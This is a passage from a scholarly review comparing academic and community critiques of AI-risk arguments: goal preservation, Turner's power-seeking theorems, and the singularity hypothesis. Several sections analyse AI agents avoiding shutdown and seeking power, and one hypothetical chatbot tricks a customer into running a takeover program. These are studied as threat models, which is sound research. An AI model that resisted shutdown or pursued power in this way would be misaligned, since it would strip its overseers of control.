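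An agent who abandons a goal might still be irrational if the goal was worth keeping for its own sake. But a defender of the classic argument can't easily use this point, because the orthogonality thesis is supposed to cover agents that don't choose their final goals for good reasons.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader simplified another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press the button to get one.

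Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian abandons her goal, any resulting failure to achieve it comes only afterward, when the goal is no longer hers.

The reader's answer is convincing. Refusing to take the necessary means is what makes someone instrumentally irrational, whether or not the failure comes later. The exception also seems too broad. If Marian knows on the first day that she will lose her goal overnight, the exception would let her pour away all the paint that afternoon without being irrational, even though she still wants the wall to be blue.

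In the discussion, Southan said that keeping a goal is usually rational, that dropping one is merely not irrational, and that the paper doesn't predict what an AI will do. Another reader argued that AI may well care about its goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would resist losing them. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it depends on what AI will be like and not only on instrumental rationality. So even if the timing problem is real, people can still expect many AI systems to protect their goals.

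A reader suggested that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the main point in a theorem about agents that judge the future by whatever goals they will have then. Southan disagreed, because those agents change their goals on purpose, while his paper says only that doing so wouldn't be irrational. The reasons do differ, and both differ from Bostrom's exceptions, in which an agent gains something by changing its goal. The timing problem therefore counts as a new weakness for now, although the objection probably fails.

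Gallow's finding that Sia will usually keep its desires is compatible with Sia being free to drop them, and nobody in this dispute thinks a rational agent must keep its goals in every situation. Gallow disagrees with Southan and colleagues about what makes a choice rational. Sia's desires rank whole histories, including the parts that come after Sia has changed or died. If Sia would most like to keep its desires and have coffee, then changing them and getting tea is worse by its current ranking, and expected utility theory forbids the change. Southan and colleagues have to say that Sia could make the change without being irrational. If they are right, Gallow's result holds for agents that maximize expected utility but not for every instrumentally rational agent.

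### From misalignment to catastrophe

An agent could keep its goals and gather some resources without harming anyone, so Thorstad asks for an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He credits Gallow's paper and one of his own earlier blog posts with distinguishing the means that would help an agent from the means it will pursue. Since Bensinger had already asked for a catastrophic version of the thesis, Thorstad adds to the distinction mainly by stating each claim precisely.

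Many people defend the catastrophic claim by arguing that we will soon deploy misaligned AI, and that misaligned AI would probably pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad replies that the term "misaligned" is too broad. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world.

He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent cares far too little about some forms of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it cares about disempowerment, but a feasible amount of something else it values would outweigh the harm. For example, an agent that counts disempowerment as a loss of a million points and every cup of green tea as a gain of one would accept our disempowerment in return for a million and one cups.

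However, swamping weakens Thorstad's example. A slight fondness for tea is harmless if each further cup matters less than the one before, but it is enough to make an agent dangerous if every cup counts the same and the agent could produce trillions of them. Defenders of the classic argument would still have to show that training produces values that add up in this way.

The usual evidence for misalignment comes from training that went wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad accepts that some such mistakes will continue, but these systems were very simple, and he expects broader training to make the mistakes rarer and narrower. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer quickly, as a machine does in a story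 of Stuart Russell's. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows that the model can identify what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do, and Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower us probably wouldn't tell us. We would learn more from watching how models act on their own.

Garfinkel complained in 2018 that toy examples don't resemble modern machine learning, and Grace argued in 2022 that values close to human ones might be good enough. Thorstad restates both objections and sharpens Grace's by describing how an AI's values would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

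## Objections to the mathematical theorems about power-seeking

Before Gallow and Tarsney asked what an agent with random goals would do, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) had proved that in many simple environments, most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. The lead author, Alexander Turner, was at Oregon State University, and his funders included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, which support work on AI risk. The paper went online in December 2019 and appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

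Insiders and Thorstad have both criticized this paper, and we know roughly when each wrote. Comparing their objections is therefore the closest test we have of whether an academic found anything insiders had missed.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues treat the world as a one-player board game. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A discount rate, γ, sets the agent's patience by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ<sup>*k*</sup>. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value at γ = 0.5 and about 90% at γ = 0.99.

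The authors define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each reward function is a possible goal, so they measure the power of a state *s* by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* can expect to collect. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

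Suppose an agent in a corridor can either shut itself down permanently or walk into a room and settle in one of two end states, A or B. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. Entering the room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average.

These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. The paper notes that shutdown has the most power if we consider only a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else. It gets around this by counting relabelings, which are all the ways to shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states. An option wins on "most" reward functions if at least as many relabelings favor it as favor the alternative.

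In the corridor example, suppose the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and the agent is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown, A and B each get the 3 in two of them, so the best state is in the room in four cases out of six.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. For every reward function that makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A gives one that makes the room best, so shutdown can't be best for more reward functions than the room. Because the room also leads to B, it is best for more of them than shutdown. In a game such as Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings open. If there were a thousand others and all the rewards differed, dying immediately would be best in one of every 1,001 ways of assigning the rewards to the endings.

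### When power is a detour

Turner announced the result under a title that called power-seeking "provably instrumentally convergent". Almost immediately, Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the published paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of his theorems.

Shah suggested an example in which you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school and then choose between a third career and college. Trade school gives you more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be your favorite, then two times in three you should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay you.

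In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which was online by December 26, 2019, Turner accepted the point. He called a relationship he had proved "a bit tautological" and said he would soften his language. By December 2020 the title of his announcement had "often" instead of "provably". The 2021 version of the paper contains an example of the same kind. One action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first action is best only a third of the time.

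Even in this model, agents don't always go where they would have the most power. Turner and colleagues' proof that they tend to do so requires the environment to have a certain structure. In the simplest case, two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in the other. Shutdown fits this description well because an agent can't do anything afterward.

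### Ofer's objections

The longest criticism of the paper came from a forum user, Ofer, who wrote as a member of the AI alignment community and reported spending more than 40 hours on it. In the main comment, Ofer discusses the version of June 1, 2021 and wonders whether NeurIPS will accept it, so the comment must date from mid-2021. Another long exchange with Turner took place around the time he was finishing a major revision, which suggests that it also dates from 2021. Both are about three years older than Thorstad's working paper.

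One of Ofer's objections was that the theorems depend on how we describe the world. We normally think of shutdown as one state, but it could be a million states that look the same to us. It would then contain more endings than anything else, and most reward functions would favor it.

Turner replied that we aren't free to choose the number of states, because it is determined by how the environment works and by what information and actions engineers give the agent. He agreed that optimal agents would tend to die immediately if "game over" really were an enormous number of states, but said that in Pac-Man it isn't. Another reader answered that this just moved the arbitrary choice to the design of the agent.

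Turner is right that the number of states is a fact about a particular system. But engineers could build two robots that behave the same way in the same building, and encode "off" as one state in the first and as a million in the second. The theorem gives opposite predictions for them. It is hard to see why this difference in encoding should be evidence of whether a robot is dangerous.

Ofer's "action logger" makes the problem worse. It is a device that records everything the agent does but has no other effect. In any environment with this device, two different series of actions can never lead to the same state, because the records differ. If every state's reward is an independent random number, every state then has the same power.

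For example, suppose the agent in the corridor makes two presses, each on a left or right button. The first press either shuts it down or sends it into the room. The second chooses A or B, or does nothing if the agent is already off. Without a recorder there are three possible endings, two of them in the room. With a recorder there are four, because "off, then left" and "off, then right" are now different states. The best ending is then in the room only half the time, so the tendency to stay on disappears. Ofer found it absurd that a harmless recorder could do this.

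Turner accepted the mathematics but objected that, with a recorder, most reward functions reward particular button presses for their own sake, much like Shah's robot whose only goal is to twitch. He also objected that the device is unrealistic, since it would have to keep recording an agent's choices after the agent was destroyed. Ofer replied that nobody needs to build a recorder, because in a deterministic world whose laws also run backward, the present state usually contains enough information to work out what the agent did earlier.

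When Turner accepted the mathematics, he added that he still expected most AI systems to have reasons to survive, because people will give them structured goals rather than random preferences about their past actions. That is sensible, but the theorem counts possible reward functions, and what most of them favor no longer matters much once the argument relies on people choosing certain kinds of goals.

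Ofer, too, argued directly that we should weight each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, rather than count them as if one would be picked at random with equal probability. Simpler reward functions are probably more likely. Turner replied that his definition of power works with any set of probabilities, so Ofer could use whichever ones seemed right. But the theorem then shows only that at least half of the relabeled versions of those probabilities favor the larger set of options. It doesn't show whether the real probabilities are among them.

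Turner and colleagues concede most of this. They write in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some relabelings than others, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, and they may be right, but they don't prove it.

Ofer's objection about chance was that the proof requires an exact relabeled copy of one set of options inside another, and randomness can rule out such a copy. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. The player can reach a particular "game over" state with certainty by running into a ghost. A player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular ending, because the ghost's final position is part of it. No exact copy exists in this case, so the theorem doesn't apply. The paper mentions that irregular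 randomness can make its condition hard to meet. Turner later argued that the condition surely doesn't have to hold exactly, since nobody expects agents to stop protecting themselves when we add a little randomness. He is probably right, but his argument relies on common sense, which the theorem was supposed to improve on.

Finally, Ofer warned people not to cite the paper as a proof of a core argument for AI risk. The paper deals with only one item on Bostrom's list, survival. Its second version had claimed that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources, but by 2021 this had become a conjecture. Readers needed about 20 definitions to understand what the theorems proved, so few would notice the difference.

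Turner disagreed with nearly all of this comment or thought it criticized claims he hadn't made. He said he had hedged more carefully than almost anybody, and the paper does state that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. But he agreed that the paper should explain more clearly where the theorems apply.

Ofer worried that counting reward functions could miss a real danger as well as exaggerate one. In one of Ofer's examples, a chatbot sells things and its reward is the money a customer pays. If some message would trick the customer into starting a program that takes over the world's computers and sends the company endless payments, an optimal chatbot will send that message or one that earns at least as much. Turner answered that this shows what is optimal for one reward function, not for most of them.

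### What Turner withdrew

Turner's most serious doubts came later and were about the paper's assumption that a trained agent wants whatever its reward function rewards. By 2022 he had decided that this was a mistake. Reward during training strengthens the behavior that came before it, but the resulting system may not be trying to get reward, just as a dog trained to sit with biscuits may keep sitting after the biscuits stop.

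If this is right, shuffling the numbers in a reward function doesn't simply shuffle the trained agent's goals. The theorem counts reward functions, and we can't turn that into a count of agents without knowing how training works.

After NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper in 2022, Turner wrote that the original paper makes this mistake "super strongly". He also called its focus on optimal behavior a misleading way to think about alignment. In a later version, Turner and colleagues added a footnote admitting that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals fairly well in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, but not in others.

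Turner withdrew only an interpretation of the theorems. Nobody has found an error in the main proofs, and he wrote that he was still proud of the paper. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raised five objections to power-seeking theorems in his November 2024 working paper. The June 2026 revision has three. It keeps "premise shifting" and "threat durability" but no longer lists the "wise fool problem". The third objection, "motivational inertness", is new and incorporates much of what he had said about designers and morality.

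Premise shifting means proving one claim when the argument depends on another. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad thinks the theorems support a different claim, that an AI already trying to disempower us would resist being shut down. That would help explain why we couldn't stop such an AI, but not why it would want to disempower us.

Another problem is that the theorems use "power" in a technical sense. An agent has power if it is in a good position to get what it wants, which might be to save whales. In 2024 Thorstad drew on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. It could hold illegitimate power over them, take away their ability to build a good life, or remove their influence over the big decisions that shape civilization. None of these follows from the theorems. An agent that regards shutdown as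 the best outcome could seek power in the technical sense by shutting itself down.

The model has only one player, so it can't represent a struggle between an agent and people over the off switch. A defender might argue that people control the switch, so an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to control people. That is plausible, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

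Thorstad's Dreamland problem is about threat durability, meaning whether a danger would survive an easy technical fix. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there.

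If we replace shutdown in the corridor example with three harmless states, called Dreamland, there are five possible endings. If all five rewards differ, the highest is in Dreamland in three cases out of five, whereas shutdown was best in only two cases out of six.

Thorstad sees two responses, both awkward for the authors. They could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see that the harmless states are all much the same and value them equally. In that case Dreamland counts as one option and is best only a third of the time, as shutdown was. But they would then be giving up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

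Dreamland probably wouldn't work as a safety measure. It would need at least as many endings as the rest of the agent's world, and engineers who could make an agent care about different ways of counting sheep could presumably make it care about obeying an order to shut down. The example is a much better argument against counting, because adding states that nobody has any reason to care about can reverse the result.

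"Motivational inertness" is the objection that we can't learn what an agent will do by shuffling its values among outcomes. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each of two states in a room on the left at 2, and each of two states in a room on the right at 1. Most ways of shuffling those numbers would make it stay on, but it will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has.

The theorems might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with shuffled values. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling, so the count doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal.

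The objection succeeds against any forecast based only on the count. But Thorstad goes further, arguing that a superintelligent AI would need only modest moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The failure of the theorems doesn't support this claim. People were already arguing about whether training will give AI decent values and whether an AI that understands them will act on them.

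In 2024 Thorstad also objected that the theorems treat AI as a wise fool. They describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but model its mind with simple tools from reinforcement learning that psychologists consider inadequate even for modeling human minds. He added that a system trained by reward may develop complicated internal goals that differ from the reward, citing 2019 work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

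The first part of this objection is weaker than it sounds. An optimal agent in the model always finds the best plan available, so it isn't stupid. The model is simple because someone else supplies the agent's values and the agent never questions them. Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon was also about whether a cleverer agent would question its values. The second part is much stronger, and Turner had said nearly the same thing about his own paper two years earlier.

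### An older theorem

Thorstad also criticized a theorem that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI published in 2015. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still do this if it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

The illustration is a universe made of bits. An agent gets one unit of energy by ruining a 1, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives more weight to some regions than others. If a 1 has a weight of 2 in our region and 5 in another, the agent gains 3 by ruining one of our 1s to make one there.

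Thorstad agrees that an agent will use up things it doesn't care about, but he finds this unsurprising, since he does the same when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He adds that the agent's designers would presumably set how much weight it gives each region. If they give our region the highest weight, the agent will bring resources to us from everywhere else.

His reply about weights misses part of the problem. The agent's utility depends on the number of 1s in our region, not on whether people are happy, so a high weight would lead it to fill the region with 1s whether or not we liked it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are too complicated for a region full of 1s to satisfy them. But as Thorstad says, they assert this separately from the theorem.

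### Comparing the two sets of objections

| Thorstad's objection | Closest earlier version | Public by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity | Ofer: the paper deals only with survival | 2021 | Restatement |
| Dreamland reverses the count | Ofer: "game over" could be a million states | 2021 | Sharpening |
| Relabeled values don't predict behavior | Ofer: weight reward functions by how likely they are | 2021 | Restatement |
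| The theorems ignore what designers will choose | Goertzel: people won't pick AI minds at random | 2010 | Restatement |
| The agent is a wise fool | Loosemore: a clever machine would question its orders | 2014 | Restatement |

Some of these labels are less certain than others. Thorstad identifies the missing premise about disempowerment more exactly than Ofer did, but the authors had already conceded that the link was missing. His example of the old lady is clearer than anything in the forum exchange, though he gives the same reason as Ofer, that the relabelings aren't equally likely. He acknowledges that Goertzel, Loosemore, and Müller and Cannon had raised the wise fool problem.

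Thorstad's Dreamland objection adds the most to what insiders had already said. Ofer had noticed that splitting one ending into many would reverse the prediction, and Turner had agreed. Thorstad turned this into a dilemma in which agents either go to Dreamland or don't value states in the way the count requires. For Pac-Man, Turner could reply that "game over" really is one state, but this reply doesn't work if engineers deliberately add more "game over" states.

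None of the five weaknesses is new. The insiders also found problems that Thorstad doesn't raise, including the detour through trade school, the recorder and the random ghost. He chose not to challenge the step from the theorems to avoiding shutdown, which was Ofer's main focus. These technical objections limit where the theorems apply, while Thorstad's would still matter even if the theorems applied everywhere.

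### What the theorems still establish

The original result does answer one common complaint, suggested by skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, that people who fear power-hungry AI are projecting human instincts onto machines. The agents in this model have no instincts or fear of death. Many of them avoid shutdown because it would keep them from the outcome their goals rank highest. So a machine can have a reason to preserve itself without a built-in drive to do so, although some goals give it no such reason.

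*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed several of the original assumptions. Agents no longer have to behave optimally or see the whole state of the world. Instead, their decision-making process has to be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect the process from one outcome to another.

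Suppose a robot can choose a cherry, an apple or a banana, and values them at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It picks at random from those worth at least 2. Averaged over the six possible orders, it picks the cherry a third of the time, as would a robot that always took the best fruit or always took the worst. If getting an apple or a banana requires power and getting a cherry doesn't, all three robots choose something that requires power two thirds of the time.

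The theorems don't imply that every careless machine will seek power. A Pac-Man player that presses buttons at random will soon die, but one that picks a random ending and steers toward it will usually have to stay alive for a long time, because most endings come late in the game. Turner expected the AI systems of that time not to seek power in the real world, because their training couldn't find the strategies that need a lot of power. He also said that a system trained to imitate people isn't retargetable in the same way, because it has a built-in bias toward what people do.

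The extension answers the objection that real AI is never optimal, and it partly answers Turner's own worry about reward, because it can apply to a training process as well as to a finished agent. But someone has to show that the training process is retargetable, and the result still counts settings and does not predict which ones developers will choose. Thorstad quotes Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced AI, and notes that they call this speculation.

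Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in a 2023 paper. One forum reader saw work of this kind as some support for the stronger claim that an individual trained agent will probably seek power, which Turner's theorems don't show. Thorstad replies that this work covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not seeking power over people. To forecast what AI systems will do, we would also need evidence about which goals training produces and how far systems with those goals would go to stay switched on.

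## Objections to the singularity hypothesis

The dispute over power-seeking is about what an AI would want, while Thorstad's other paper on AI risk is about whether it would ever become strong enough to get it. He first wrote it as a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Many earlier critics doubted that "general intelligence" is a clear idea, or that machines will reach the human level soon. Thorstad accepts both claims for the sake of argument. He objects only to the claim that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind.

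### Five reasons to doubt fast growth

Most supporters of the singularity hypothesis expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are, or to exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. Thorstad's first objection is that this is so unlikely on its face that we should believe it only on very strong evidence. Rapid growth usually ends. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion.

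His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond become harder to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

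Third, one bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If we can't speed up one tenth of a process, the whole will never run more than ten times as fast, however much we speed up the rest. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. People have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so we may already be close to the best algorithms.

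The fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

Finally, better hardware doesn't bring equally large gains in intelligence. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

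This last reason depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. So a program that gains rating points at a steady pace is improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth, and these odds are one such measure, though not obviously the right one. He can fairly answer that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should say which scale they mean.

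### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's formula

Thorstad uses the five reasons to set a standard for arguments in favor of the singularity hypothesis, then asks whether the two best-known philosophical ones meet it. The reasons don't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

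Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also switches between intelligence and skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. If Chalmers means skill at design throughout, it isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These objections succeed and leave the proportionality thesis without support, although it could still be true.

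Bostrom's 2014 book has a more detailed argument, built on a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires a lot of effort during a long period of low recalcitrance.

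Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe improvements that could well happen: engineers could simplify a computer copy of a human brain so that it ran faster, let an AI read the whole Library of Congress, or buy better hardware. But Thorstad sees no reason to think any of these would make an AI superintelligent. He thinks the other two merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion: that a single clever insight might be enough, and that an AI might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then rapidly improve itself.

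Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. An AI that becomes twice as intelligent then puts twice the effort into a problem that is half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. He again cites Moore's law as evidence. If computers double in capacity every 18 months while design effort stays constant, each additional unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

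He is right on both counts, but the first correction matters much less than he suggests. He concludes that hardware became more recalcitrant, which is true only of the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each *unit*. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If effort rose only eighteen-fold over the same period, the effort needed to add one more transistor, and so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense, fell by a factor of over 100,000.

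Thorstad's case against Bostrom's formula depends on his second correction. If each doubling of the number of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence became eighteen times harder to add, and the formula no longer predicts an intelligence explosion.

### What insiders had already written

Insiders had been arguing about these growth assumptions since the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. The fullest treatment is Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. What mattered in the reactor was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

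- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 and each improvement leads to a smaller one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that world output would double every month to every year.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and a single system can improve itself quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

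Yudkowsky's argument for a fizzle gave two of Thorstad's five reasons eleven years earlier: most tasks require exponentially more computing power for linear gains, and the easy improvements soon run out. He even used chess as an example and mentioned that Intel had to spend exponentially more on research. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, also wrote about bottlenecks in 2017. But Yudkowsky remarked in a footnote that he knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length. Thorstad's paper comes close to doing so, although he argues only that the case for an explosion is too weak.

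Yudkowsky's main reply to the fizzle comes from evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors became cleverer. But going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size suggests something similar. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better brain design had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, their brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy.

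Thorstad cites Yudkowsky's report but answers only Chalmers and Bostrom in detail, so he doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. That argument is better than Chalmers's single observation, but not very strong. Yudkowsky admits that the evidence is hard to quantify, and evolution has only taken intelligence as far as the human level, so we can't tell from it how hard it is to go further.

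Other insiders expected slower progress. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy very quickly, someone will build one that can do so slightly less quickly. He defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented in modern history. Garfinkel also expressed doubts in 2018 about a sudden jump in ability.

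Two reports for Open Philanthropy then put diminishing returns into formal models, one by David Roodman (2020) and the other by Davidson (2021). Davidson's report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. In the richest economies, income per person has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years the growth of world output sped up greatly. Davidson attributes this to a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace human workers, a richer economy can once again create more workers, and growth could speed up even though each new idea takes more work.

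Thorstad correctly cites both reports as evidence that supporters of fast growth accept diminishing returns, but he doesn't discuss why their models can still produce an explosion. He adds a careful definition of the hypothesis, much better data on research productivity, and a line-by-line check of Chalmers and Bostrom. His second, third and fifth reasons sharpen points that Yudkowsky and Chollet had already made. Yudkowsky had also considered physical limits. He expected growth to reach them eventually but thought they were high. Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's use of Moore's law also sharpens an earlier point, since Yudkowsky had noted Intel's rising costs. The blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly attributes much of the progress in chips to growing effort and calls the case for falling recalcitrance "ambiguous".

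### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find

A simple model shows what diminishing returns can and can't rule out. Let *r* be the number of times AI capability doubles each time total research to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research per month.

To double capability once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the doubling before it. But the researchers are now twice as productive, so we divide by 2 to find how the time changes:

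Next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results look like this:

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times as much | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times as much | 16.2 months | 53 years |

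In the top row, each doubling is 78% harder than the last, so good ideas are getting harder to find. Progress still speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and capability would go to infinity after about nine years if nothing intervened. In the bottom row, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress gradually becomes very slow.

In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of improvement will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. The table shows that this is wrong whenever *r* is above 1. The paper itself makes only the weaker claim that diminishing returns, compounded over many cycles, would put substantial downward pressure on growth. That is true, but whether the pressure is enough to slow the pace depends on *r*.

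Thorstad's own figures for chips don't support his argument here. Research rose eighteen-fold, which is slightly more than four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so *r* is about 5. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison without the numbers, observing that computing power doubled faster than Intel's costs did.

He also worked through what might happen if the chip researchers were running on the chips. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, the next doubling would take 9 months, the next 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. That calculation assumes constant effort, which is the mistake Thorstad found in Bostrom. With *r* at 5, speed reaches infinity after about 42 months instead of 36.

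Neither number is credible, and Yudkowsky didn't believe his own. Chip researchers have to wait for factories no matter how fast they think, and more transistors may lead to only slightly better research. But the eighteen-fold fall in productivity is by itself only weak evidence against the singularity hypothesis, though it sounds like the most damaging fact in Thorstad's paper.

### Replies on the forum

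*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In response, Jaime Sevilla objected that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided AI can do most useful tasks and a richer economy can build more AI. Thorstad readily agreed that diminishing returns aren't a decisive obstacle. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt and then asked whether anybody had an argument strong enough to overcome them.

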